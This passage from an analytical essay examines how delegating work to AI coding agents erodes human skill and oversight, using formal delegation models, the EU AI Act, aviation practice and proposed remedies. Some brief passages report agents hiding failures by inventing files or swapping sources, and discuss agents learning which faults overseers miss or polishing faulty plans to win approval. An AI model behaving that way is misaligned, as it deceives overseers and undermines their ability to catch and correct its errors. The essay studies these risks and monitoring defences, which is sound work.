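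θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

With Δ = 2 and 30 percent delegation, skill settles at 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6), or about 0.54. An expert would decline to that level and a beginner would rise to it. At 10 percent delegation, both would end up at about 0.82. A fixed amount of delegation therefore causes some skill loss, but the loss stops by itself.

If the worker can adjust how much she delegates to the AI, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, or no skill with full delegation. Between them is a saddle point, where she is exactly as good as the AI and her learning cancels her forgetting. She could stay there, but a slight change in her skill or delegation could send her toward either outcome.

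The boundary through the saddle point gives a critical delegation level for each level of skill. Someone who starts above it eventually loses her skill, and someone who starts below it eventually reaches full skill. Two developers who start with almost the same skill and habits could therefore end up at opposite extremes if they are on different sides of the boundary. The critical level is lower for beginners, so they can't safely delegate as much as experts can.

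### What a better agent changes

The saddle point is at θ = θₐ and

p = (1 − θₐ) / (1 − θₐ + Δθₐ)

With Δ = 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, the delegation level at the saddle point is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 1/3. If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, that level drops to 0.2 / (0.2 + 1.6), or 1/9. The saddle point also moves to a higher level of human skill, so a person with a skill of 0.8 or less can now delegate at most about 11 percent of her tasks without crossing the boundary.

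With the weaker agent, a developer with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 20 percent of her bugs is heading for full skill, because she delegates less than her critical level of 1/3. If a new model raises the agent's skill to 0.8 overnight, her critical level falls to 1/9 or less, and delegating the same 20 percent now leads to losing her skill.

She would have little warning that her skill was going to decline, because an early test would show her improving. With κ = 3, her skill first rises from 0.50 to about 0.52 while her delegation climbs from 20 to about 30 percent, and only then begins to fall.

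Huang and Vishnoi prove that a person who starts out less skilled than the AI she uses eventually does worse than if she had practised without it, even if her early results are better. A better AI can make this early advantage last longer, because she would need more time to surpass the AI by practising alone. In their equations, a person who starts at a skill level of 0.4 and practises without AI needs about seven times as long to reach 0.8 as to reach 0.5.

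This proof depends on the strong assumption that anyone who practises without AI eventually becomes better than the AI. If a developer could never match the agent, however much she practised, delegating would keep giving better results. Losing her skill would then matter only when the agent failed or somebody had to check its work.

Her opinion of the agent's skill matters as well as its actual skill. If she believes that an agent with a skill of 0.5 has a skill of 0.8, she adjusts her delegation as though it did, and her critical level falls as far as it would with an agent that skilled. An employer can counter this by making delegation less convenient. In the model, adding a penalty of 0.21 to the squared error of an agent with a skill of 0.8 makes it only as tempting as one with a skill of 0.5, because 0.2² + 0.21 = 0.5².

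### A manager who foresees the loss

The person in this model reacts only to current performance, so one might expect foresight to solve the problem. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, show that it may not. They model a manager who knows exactly how much skill a worker will lose by using AI, and who chooses the amount of use that maximises the total value of her output over time. Output now counts for more than output later. If the worker's maximum skill is 1, her output and the change in her skill are:

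output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

S′ = κ(1 − u − S)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The worker's skill, which equals her output without AI | Starts at 1 |
| u | How much she uses AI, from 0 to 1 | Chosen by the manager |
| α | What AI adds regardless of who uses it | 1 |
| β | How much the AI's contribution grows with the user's skill | 1 |
| γ | How quickly the gains shrink with more use, since people hand over the easiest tasks first | 1 |
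| κ | How fast skill grows and fades, per year | 0.3 |
| δ | How steeply the manager discounts future output, per year | 0.1 |

Here κ is the speed at which a person's skill changes, whereas Huang and Vishnoi used it for the speed at which she changes her delegation.

With β = 1, AI helps skilled and unskilled workers equally, and the manager's best choice is

u = [α − κ/(δ + κ)] / 2γ = (1 − 0.75) / 2 = 0.125

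The 0.75 is the present value of the skill that the worker will lose. Her output first jumps from 1 to about 1.11, then falls as her skill declines towards 0.875. It drops below 1 after about seven years and settles near 0.98.

The manager accepts this because he values the early gains more than the later losses. If the worker discounts the future at the same rate and cares only about her output, she gains too. Her total discounted output is about 1.6 percent higher than without AI, although she ends up permanently less productive.

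Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases in which the worker would have been better off overall without AI. This can happen when the manager is less patient than the worker. A manager who expects to stay for three years might have a discount rate of about 0.33, and would then set the worker's AI use at 0.26. The worker's output would jump to 1.19, fall below 1 after about four and a half years, and settle at 0.93.

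For a worker whose own discount rate is still 0.1, this total is only about 0.3 percent lower than without AI, but her unassisted skill has fallen by about a quarter. The manager may have left before her output fell. With these numbers, she is worse off whenever her AI use exceeds 0.25, twice the level she would choose for herself.

In this example, AI helps everyone equally, so losing skill doesn't lead workers to use it more. The loop appears only when β is below 1, which means AI helps weaker workers more. Those workers then use AI more, lose skill, and benefit even more from using it. In one of the paper's examples, workers who start below about a third of their maximum skill eventually lose all their skill, while those who start above that level reach the maximum.

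When β is above 1, the loop corrects itself. A worker who loses skill gets less out of the AI, so she uses it less and regains the skill. The loop's behavior therefore depends heavily on whether agents help experts or novices more. Anthropic found that experts had more success with its coding agent, but they would probably have had more success without it too. To estimate β, researchers would have to compare how much the agent adds to each group's output.

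### When failures become rare

A company might want to preserve just enough skill for someone to take over when the AI fails. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, calculate how much practice this takes. In their model, the AI fails with probability π, and the worker then does the task alone. The firm chooses her engagement, h, which is how much of the work it routes through her even when the AI could do it. Her skill stays level when

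h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here γ is the rate at which she loses skill while the AI does the work, and φ is the rate at which she learns when engaged. With γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, the values from one of the paper's examples, the required engagement rises steeply as failures become rarer.

| How often the AI fails | Engagement needed to keep skill level |
|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 57% |
| 10% of the time | 86% |
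| 1% of the time | 98% |

When the AI agent fails, an engaged worker gets practice at doing the task alone. Once failures become rare, the firm has to provide that practice deliberately.

A firm that maximises profit does the opposite. In the model, involving the worker lowers output today because she is less productive than the AI. Her skill is useful only when the AI fails, so it is worth less to the firm as failures become rarer. Singh and colleagues find that a firm whose workers cannot leave reduces their engagement as it expects the AI to become more reliable, so Bainbridge's irony can result from a financial incentive.

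The firm may be right to do so if it loses only some output when a failure happens. But the model doesn't include other damage, such as charging thousands of customers twice. If rare failures can be that expensive, a capable fallback is worth more than the firm calculates.

A firm might offer more practice to attract workers who can change employers, since skill raises their future wages, but those workers can take that skill to a competitor. In one of the paper's examples with two identical firms, the firm that trains its workers earns 7.47 per worker, while the firm that relies on the other's training earns 7.73.

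The 98 percent figure depends on the model's assumption about how people learn. If they learned simply by working with an AI that functions, the required engagement would be 37.5 percent no matter how often the AI failed. The model also assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI never lose skill, so it can't represent an expert who starts out better than the AI and gets worse by relying on it.

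### What could weaken the loop

All three models start with a single skill. A developer has several, and they probably fade at different speeds, as steering and navigation did for the airline pilots. Huang and Vishnoi simulate a version with two skills and still find two stable outcomes, but that version uses one delegation level for both skills. A real developer could let the agent write routine code and keep tracing the difficult bugs herself, which might protect the skill she needs most.

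Caosun and Aral acknowledge that a worker who delegates routine coding could improve at designing systems or judging an agent's output, and that these gains could outweigh the skills she loses. Their model, however, assumes that using AI always reduces skill overall.

The assumption that people learn nothing from the AI's work conflicts with the experiment in which students learned more from writing an essay with ChatGPT. It is also why full delegation reduces skill to zero in the basic model. When Huang and Vishnoi allow people to learn from the AI's work, some skill remains. If this learning is half as strong as forgetting (with Δ = 2), a person who delegates everything to an agent with a skill of 0.8 keeps a skill of about 0.27, which is still a severe loss.

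Designers can also try to help people learn more. For tasks such as performance driving, *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes assistance that steers users into situations they can learn from while keeping their performance high. Users of today's coding agents would mostly have to create such situations themselves.

The loop also requires people to change how much they delegate when their relative performance changes. In the photograph experiment, showing people their own results and the AI's didn't change how much they delegated. If developers are equally slow to react, their delegation could stay roughly constant for a long time, and their skill would settle at an intermediate level. Their employer could still have them delegate more.

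Competition can slow the loop as well. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) simulate a population and assume that AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things. They find that skill loss locks people into using AI only if it outweighs this loss of originality. Competition should matter more for advertising slogans than for bug fixes, because a bug fix is still useful when another company has made the same one.

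When lock-in occurs, it is hard to reverse. In one of the paper's examples, a fully skilled person working alone earns a benefit of 1. The population switches to AI when AI's basic benefit reaches about 0.93, but switches back only when that benefit falls to about 0.33. After switching to AI, people lose so much skill that even a much worse AI is still better than working alone.

A drop in output during an AI outage wouldn't prove that workers had lost skill. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows that an unreliable AI can reduce productivity even if everyone's skill stays the same. People put in less effort because they expect the AI to work, and are then less prepared when it fails. To tell lost skill from low effort, a company would have to test people who knew in advance that they would be working without the AI.

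### Rates that nobody has measured

The equations show what could happen, but a company would also need to know how quickly. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate the rates in their model, but illustrate the method with invented data. Real estimates would require researchers to repeatedly give people randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. Results from the tasks people choose to keep for themselves would be misleading, because those tasks may be unusually easy or interesting.

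In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) use real findings on the Turkish pupils, the Polish colonoscopy doctors, users of satellite navigation and airline pilots. For each group, they choose the forgetting rate that reproduces a single observed decline. This makes a good fit almost certain, so the fit doesn't test the model. They report that the rates differ by a factor of about 25, but they compare a rate per session with a rate per month. They also treat the 38 percent of pilots who made one navigation error as evidence of a 38 percent loss of ability, with no earlier test for comparison.

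*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) arrives at a similar model with two stable states and grades the evidence for each part. The evidence that unused skills fade is strong. A meta-analysis of 53 studies found almost no loss immediately after training but a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. Krakauer rates the evidence for two stable states as only moderate and indirect. A direct test would give the same people more access to a tool and then less, to see whether they stayed dependent on it.

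The many models that produce the same two outcomes share most of their assumptions, including that practice builds skill, that delegation erodes it, and that people with less skill often have more reason to delegate. Their agreement shows that the loop follows from these assumptions under a range of conditions, but it does not amount to several independent pieces of evidence that the loop occurs at work.

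Existing data rarely separate the effect of reliance on skill from the effect of skill on reliance. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who had asked for AI help went on to place 3.42 items correctly per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. They may have practiced less because of the help, or they may have asked for it because they were slower to begin with. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary delegation and skill independently and follow people for long enough to see each affect the other.

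### What unaided skill is worth

Even with accurate rates, the right amount of AI use would depend on how much people value being able to work without AI. Caosun and Aral add a term, ω, for what skill is worth to the worker beyond her output in her current job. For example, a software engineer in a city with many employers can use her skill to get another job.

In the first example, the patient manager's choice of 0.125 made the worker slightly better off when only her output counted. But if the additional value of her skill is more than a sixth of its value in output, the same choice makes her worse off than having no AI. If it is more than a third, she would prefer not to use AI at all.

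A firm may also undervalue skill because the savings from AI are easier to see than the loss of skill. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the argument from one worker to successive groups of employees. In all its calculations, AI reduces the wage bill whether or not the firm is still training people to replace its experts, so no one can tell from the savings whether that training continues.

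Customers also benefit when somebody can catch an agent's mistakes, but neither the manager's output nor the worker's career prospects fully reflect that benefit. Counting it would favour more practice for workers, at least on work that somebody must be able to check.

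## Whether people can stay competent to oversee agents

To keep its overseers competent, a company first has to know what they must be able to do. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by whether it makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. By that standard, a developer who reads 200 changes and lets every bad one through has achieved nothing.

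In the least demanding form of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe, people only take over when the AI fails. Spotting bad output and overriding it is harder. Overriding only the bad output is hardest, but it may let the person and the AI do better together than either would alone.

### Four abilities

To oversee an agent competently, a person must be able to notice a problem, judge the work, intervene in time and take over. A developer who asks an agent to add a discount to the payment page would need these abilities if the agent started rewriting the records of past orders.

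| Ability | What she has to do | Hands-on task skill | Knowledge of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | See that the agent is touching past orders | Needed when nothing looks wrong | Very useful, because she knows where it tends to go wrong |
| Judging | Decide whether the new calculation is right | Essential | Helps her decide what to check |
| Intervening | Stop the agent before it overwrites the orders | Tells her which steps she can't undo | Essential, including how to stop it and what it leaves half done |
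| Taking over | Restore the orders and finish the job | Essential | Needed only to find out what the agent has changed |

Most entries in the table rest on reasoning, but the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues supports part of it. In that experiment, better programmers fixed more hidden faults. Fixing a hidden fault takes both noticing and judging, so the experiment can't separate the two. It also didn't test whether people could stop an agent in the middle of a dangerous action.

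A developer who is good at reviewing an agent's code may be poor at judging which of its actions to approve, or the reverse. Wu and colleagues point out that researchers have studied the two separately, although a developer with a coding agent does both within one task. It is unclear whether developers who read code carefully also look closely at the commands they approve.

An overseer also needs to understand the particular code she is responsible for. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that adjusts how much a coding agent may do alone. In its survey of 21 experienced users, 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code. A developer can lose this understanding without forgetting anything, because the agent keeps changing the code.

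Handing control to a person is technically easy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives the example of Operator, an OpenAI agent whose user can take over its web browser. Whether the user can then finish the job depends on their skill.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under the current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that supply such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

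- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

This list covers noticing, judging and intervening. An overseer could meet every item and still be unable to take over the work herself.

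Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the article suits agents badly because it assumes people can follow the system's behaviour as it happens and can stop or reverse it. If an agent has already sent 300 refunds, there may be no safe state to return to. They also find that the supplier must design oversight measures, but the organisation that uses the system has little clear duty to put them into practice. That organisation must still assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

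Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk. An agent that helps decide who gets into a university would probably be high-risk, but one that repairs an online shop probably wouldn't.

Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as education and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same amendment requires companies to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

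Companies also lack detailed standards to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer recognises her own automation bias. Without such a definition, a company may find it easier to document a training course and a stop button than to measure how many faults its overseers catch.

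### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person can't simply supply the oversight such rules require, because using agents wears down the abilities that oversight depends on. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer." The evidence for the several steps in their argument varies a great deal.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People can't keep up with agents, so they check less closely | Fairly direct. Developers describe such shortcuts, and reviewers of agents' code approve more and comment less over time |
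| They lose the skills that checking requires | Indirect. Results from doctors and pilots are mixed, and AI users mostly report on themselves |
| With less skill, they miss more faults | Direct but limited. Weaker programmers caught fewer faults, but nobody measured the same people before and after a loss |
| AI companies train later systems on careless approvals | No direct evidence. Companies do commonly train models on human feedback |
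| The later systems are harder to oversee | Indirect. People prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them |

The last two steps can form a feedback loop, which Mitchell and colleagues rightly call "potential". A tired overseer might approve a doubtful plan because the explanation reads well, when an alert one might have rejected it. If the agent's makers count approval as success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next overseer's job harder. This can happen without anyone intending it.

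Tired overseers would make the problem worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent can present a faulty plan either frankly or in a polished way. Alert overseers approve 10 percent of the frank versions and 15 percent of the polished ones, while tired overseers approve 30 and 60 percent. If the agent is trained on approvals, polishing a faulty plan raises its chance of being rewarded by 5 percentage points with alert overseers and by 30 with tired ones.

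But Mitchell and colleagues mention that AI companies are shifting towards training on feedback from other AI systems, and see this as one more reason to doubt that human feedback can keep correcting models. The shift also weakens their feedback loop, because a system gains less from careless overseers when it learns less from people's approval.

Mitchell and colleagues' evidence on skill also doesn't fully support their slogan. Most of it concerns people who stopped doing a task, not people who oversaw it carefully. A developer who reads an agent's code closely for five years gets a lot of practice at judging code, though little at writing it or tracing faults alone. They also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That doesn't establish that these people lost an ability, since their brains may only have done less work during the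 task.

Mitchell and colleagues also raise the risk that agents might learn which failures people overlook. Researchers have already seen agents hide failures by inventing files or quietly swapping one source for another. To go further and put its failures where a particular overseer won't look, an agent would have to predict what that person won't inspect. Mitchell and colleagues present this only as a possibility.

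### Supervision as a new skill

Perhaps people don't need to keep the old skills. Most programmers can't read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, and they rarely have to. They learned to test their programs instead. On this view, developers who work with agents are making the same kind of change, and the loss of skills that people worry about today is part of that transition.

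The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues offers some support for this. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults (28 percent) in their first three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 (51 percent) in the next three. People don't become much better programmers in one session, so they had probably become better at overseeing, or at least more willing to try. Every participant got this feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice. Still, the improvement suggests that people can learn part of the job quickly.

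Experienced users of coding agents interrupt them more often. This is consistent with supervision being a skill that people learn, though they may interrupt for other reasons.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents differ from earlier tools. A search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. They also doubt people will have time to adapt, because agents change so fast. This second point seems to apply more to methodical overseers than to casual ones, since a careful developer's knowledge of where her agent goes wrong can become outdated whenever its maker releases a new model.

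The comparison with compilers fails mainly because a compiler translates a precise program by fixed rules, while an agent turns a loose request into one of many possible programs, and somebody has to decide whether it is the right one. Where people can check a result without knowing how to produce it, as an accountant can check a total, supervision may well replace the old skill, but it can't where the person has to finish the job when the agent fails. In the only experiment here that measured both programming skill and experience with agents, programming skill was associated with catching faults and experience with agents was not.

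### Leaving routine checks to machines

Another answer is to let machines do the routine checking, which people do badly. Automated tests run the same way on the 200th edit as on the first. People could then set goals, review plans and look at a few important choices. Some developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already work much like this, putting their effort into plans and tests rather than reading code.

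A monitoring system could also find the choices worth a person's attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitors can find consequential choices that an agent didn't point out to the user, such as departures from its instructions or assumptions it made when the requirements were incomplete. The monitor also has to locate the evidence for each choice so that the user can verify it.

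A monitor that flags an agent's suspect choices could help a developer greatly, but only if she can still recognise mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 200 choices in a long task and five of them are wrong. A developer who skims all 200 might catch two. If a monitor flags 20 choices, including four of the wrong ones, she can study each flagged choice properly. If she recognises three of those four, she catches more mistakes while reviewing a tenth as many choices. But if her skill has faded and she recognises only one, she does worse than when she skimmed everything.

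Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this position. Their proposals include automatic checks of anything that doesn't require judgement, and "guardian agents" that would warn an overseer when her attention seems to fade. They object to relying on tools alone, because people rarely study explanations in detail, and an explanation can be wrong or lead people to trust the agent more than they should.

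A small experiment suggests that people should take part in an agent's work before the final review. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people used both an ordinary agent and PISTA, an agent that divides its work into steps the user can inspect and change. Taking part in the steps affected the results and people's understanding of the task. The paper concludes that meaningful oversight requires taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, rather than better review afterwards. An experiment with 16 people and one comparison agent is too limited to establish this, since a better review tool might also have helped. Still, the experiment is evidence against dividing work so that people see only the plan and the finished product.

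Machine checking is probably the best available way to help people notice an agent's faults, at least those that a test can define. It helps much less when people have to exercise judgment, and hardly at all when they have to take over from the agent. It also leaves people with the hardest decisions and removes the easier work they used to learn from, much as Bainbridge described.

### Remedies and their evidence

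Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 measures that could keep overseers competent. They took most from earlier research and added a few of their own, but did not test any of them. The evidence for six of the main measures varies greatly from one to the next.

| Remedy | What it should help most | Main evidence | Test on people overseeing AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without AI | Judging and taking over | Flight simulations | Apparently none |
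| Simulator drills | Noticing and taking over | Aviation | Partial, in a laboratory study with planted faults |
| Tests of unassisted performance | Detecting a loss of skill | Pilots and doctors | Apparently none as a regular practice |
| Committing to a judgement first | Judging | Decision aids and medicine | Apparently none |
| Rotation | Noticing | Research on vigilance | Apparently none |
| Deliberate pauses | Judging and intervening | The spreadsheet experiment | Yes, but with only 16 people |

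The best evidence for scheduling work without AI is still the 1996 experiment with ten minutes of manual work. Nobody has shown how much manual work developers need to keep their skills for years, and estimates from the model of human fallbacks vary widely depending on how people learn.

The extra time this practice takes is easier to estimate. If a repair takes 60 minutes by hand and 38 with an agent, doing every tenth repair by hand adds 220 minutes to every 100 repairs, or about 6 percent. That would easily be worthwhile for a company if a capable overseer prevented one serious failure a year. But the developer would have to choose some bugs that are hard for the agent, since practising on easy ones wouldn't prepare her for its failures.

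Drills let people practise handling rare failures without waiting for them to happen. A company could take an old incident, restore the code to its earlier state and ask a developer to find the fault in the agent's work, then repair it alone. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did something similar, then learned what they had missed, and their improvement between the two rounds is encouraging. The drills would have to vary, though, because airline pilots who said they had practised instrument failures did no better when the failures came unexpectedly.

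Testing people's unassisted performance shows whether any of this is working. Signals that are easier to collect are a poor substitute. In the same experiment, neither heart and breathing measurements nor eye movements reliably separated the faults people fixed from those they missed, which weakens the case for a guardian agent that would watch for fading attention. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 where they didn't, but repairing a fault takes time, so the longer time may not reflect closer attention. They spent a smaller share of their time typing on the tasks where they succeeded, so a company that counted keystrokes could mistake careful reading for idleness.

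People's sense of how thoroughly they had checked was more useful than their confidence. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden fault and missed another. On average, they rated their checking almost one point higher out of five on the task where they fixed the fault. But finding a fault may itself make people feel thorough. Mitchell and colleagues add that measuring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their scores.

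### What aviation does about flying by hand

Aviation has the longest experience of asking skilled people to practise what a machine normally does. In January 2013, the FAA sent airlines a safety alert after an analysis of flights, incidents and accidents found an increase in manual flying errors. The agency warned that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly when something went wrong. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low and to include manual flying in their training. Longer guidance followed in 2022. Vogl and colleagues also warn that static automation increases the risk of skill loss.

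The alert was advice, so airlines and pilots could ignore it. But US regulations require airline pilots to practise in simulators, both flying arrivals and departures by hand and flying with unreliable airspeed readings.

A pilot who practises steering by hand on a real flight has less attention for everything else, and the other pilot has to watch more closely. The FAA also advised pilots to practise outside the airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation, which includes most airliners' cruising altitudes. That leaves mainly the climb and the descent, which are short and often busy. Simulator sessions avoid these problems, but the airline has to pay for the simulator and for the pilots' time while they aren't carrying passengers.

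It is also unclear how much the advice helps. The FAA had evidence of a problem but no trial comparing pilots who practised with pilots who didn't. Voluntary practice is easy to skip, and few of the pilots Casner and colleagues tested said they ever flew fully by hand.

Flying by hand also wouldn't have helped those pilots much with navigation, their weaker skill, because a pilot can steer while the computer still works out the route. To be ready to take over completely, pilots also need to practise navigating and diagnosing faults. A company could make the same mistake by asking its developers to write one simple function a week by hand. Even if everyone did the exercise, it would only preserve the skill that fades slowly.

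### Committing, pausing and rotating

Practice requires people to spend time working without the agent, but some remedies change how they work with it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers record their own view before they see the AI's, so that its answer doesn't become their starting point. Similarly, the tutoring chatbot that gave Turkish pupils hints instead of answers left them to do some of the thinking.

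In the medical studies that Liu and colleagues pooled, however, clinicians did better when they worked with the AI from the start. People who have already committed to an answer may ignore good advice as well as bad. Committing first may be a mistake if the aim is the most accurate joint answer. It makes more sense when the person's job is to catch the AI's errors, because their independence is then worth some loss of accuracy.

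A developer can write down what the program should do before she sees an agent's changes, even if she can't form a view of 40 changed files in advance. If she works out beforehand that a customer should pay 50 pounds, she is less likely to accept 49.50 just because the agent's explanation sounds reasonable. This takes little effort, and she can keep the example as a test.

Deliberate pauses stop the agent until a person has looked at something. The spreadsheet experiment supports involving people during the work, but it doesn't show how often an agent should stop. Frequent requests soon become routine, and users already approve nearly all of them. Of the 21 developers in the *Hedwig* survey, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their preferences don't prove that fewer pauses are safer, but a person is more likely to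 look carefully when an agent pauses before rewriting past orders than when it pauses for the fiftieth time that morning.

Users may resist even well-placed pauses. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their overreliance, which gives agent makers a commercial reason to leave the pauses out.

Rotation deals with tiredness, since nobody can watch a quiet display well for long. But a developer who takes over a colleague's agent at two o'clock doesn't know why it abandoned its first plan at noon. Operators of manual plants came in early to avoid this problem, and an overseer would need similar time to catch up. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between versions of the same task with and without AI. A developer could then spend one day a week fixing bugs in her own part of the code, which would give her a break from supervising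 and keep her familiar with the agent's changes.
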